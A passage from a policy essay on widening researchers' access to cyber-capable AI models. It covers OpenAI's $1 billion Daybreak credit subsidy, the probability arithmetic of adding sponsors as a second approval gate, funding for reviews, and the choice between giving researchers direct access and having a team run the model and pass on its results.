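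Some access doesn't need a broker. In *Alternatives to Social Science One*, Levi and Rajala (2020) thought Social Science One's design was reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals, but pointed out that researchers had done good work with less sensitive company data without sending a long proposal to a third party. Levi and Rajala were themselves developing one of the alternatives. Their argument also applies to cyber models, since a maintainer who wants help sorting bug reports shouldn't have to go through the same process as someone who wants an exploit.

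### OpenAI's subsidised credits

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidise Daybreak for defenders with small budgets, giving priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The subsidy started in the United States, and OpenAI planned to include partner countries within weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) explains that the money is credit for OpenAI products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months.

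There seems to be no public count of the recipients. The 2,000 organisations and workspaces were already using Daybreak when OpenAI made the announcement, so that figure does not measure what the credits achieved. OpenAI also began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of American public bodies with security. The pilot combines access with training for a first group of public-sector and water-system defenders, but OpenAI has not said how large that group is.

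The credits mainly address cost. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* asks applicants what their organisation protects, and warns that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. According to The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment*, the form asks separately whether applicants need access, funding or both. A small water company that couldn't afford Daybreak may benefit a good deal. Among the five researchers, only the maintainer belongs to a group that OpenAI names, and a discount doesn't help somebody who is too young or can't reveal her name.

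### When an intermediary adds a second gate

Supporters expect intermediaries to widen access, but that depends on whether researchers are required to use one or can choose to. Suppose a developer's own checks would admit 50% of capable, well-meaning researchers, and a group of universities would vouch for 60%, independently of the developer's decisions.

- If either approval is enough, reach rises to 80%, because the universities rescue 60% of the half that the developer would reject: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.
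- If researchers need both approvals, reach falls to 30%: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

The gain is smaller if the universities look for the same credentials as the developer. They might approve everyone the developer would have approved and only another 10% of researchers. Reach would then rise from 50% to 60% if either approval were enough. If researchers needed both, it would stay at 50% and everyone would have more paperwork.

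Individuals can already apply directly for the lowest tiers, so requiring a sponsor there could only shut people out. Developers should keep that direct route and introduce sponsors first for exploit development, where individuals now have no way to get access and even a demanding sponsor would admit more of them than the current rules do.

Having several sponsors helps if they look for different things. Three sponsors that each independently admit 30% of good researchers would together admit about 66% (1 − 0.7³). If all three require a degree and an employer, they will admit the same 30%. A developer could choose one sponsor that knows bounty hunters, another that knows maintainers, and a third that tests the skills of people nobody knows.

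Somebody also has to pay to review the difficult cases. Social Science One subsidised outside ethics reviews for applicants from developing countries. At the earlier illustrative cost of $800 for an eight-hour check, $10 million would pay for 12,500 checks, more than one for each of the roughly 7,200 outside finders Mosk counted in 2024. The $10 million is 1% of OpenAI's commitment, although reviewers would need cash instead of credits.

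Without such money, a sponsor that may have to answer for misuse will tend to choose its own members and people with familiar credentials. The developer could reserve half of each sponsor's places for outsiders and require the sponsor to explain any it leaves empty. The developer should also let people apply directly after a sponsor refuses them, without treating the refusal as evidence of bad character.

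### Passing on results instead

A scheme that gives few people access can still protect many. CERT Polska's small team used restricted access to study MikroTik's routers, and anyone who installed the resulting patches benefited. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that CERT Polska confirmed the fixes stopped the attacks it had observed. Giving the self-taught researcher an account would have helped those router owners only if she happened to study the same software.

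Passing on results also avoids some of the danger. With the hours assumed earlier, a national team of 30 could vet 1,125 researchers in a year or run the model on request 112 times. If careful vetting leaves 2 in 1,000 who misuse the model, two or three of those 1,125 would do so. The team would have far more control over 112 cases its own staff handled. But for the 112 cases to do as much good in total, before counting the harm from misuse, each would need to do about ten times as much good as a year's access for an average researcher.

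That is plausible for a router flaw that attackers are already using, but less so for routine requests, especially if the person asking could have done the work herself. Extra access may also protect fewer users than you would expect from the number of accounts, because maintainers are already short of people to write patches.

One argument for giving outside researchers direct access is that they would choose different software to examine. Staff who run a model at an institution will mostly examine software that the institution or its funders consider important. Outside researchers know other software, and Mosk found that they moved towards code that Mythos Preview had not reached. A self-taught researcher who has spent years repairing dental clinics' computers may know of a program that no bank uses and no national team has heard of.

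A team that runs the model for others could still test for a flaw that the 17-year-old or the pseudonymous researcher already suspected. But finding the flaw may take hundreds of prompts and many wrong guesses about unfamiliar code, which is much harder to hand to someone else.
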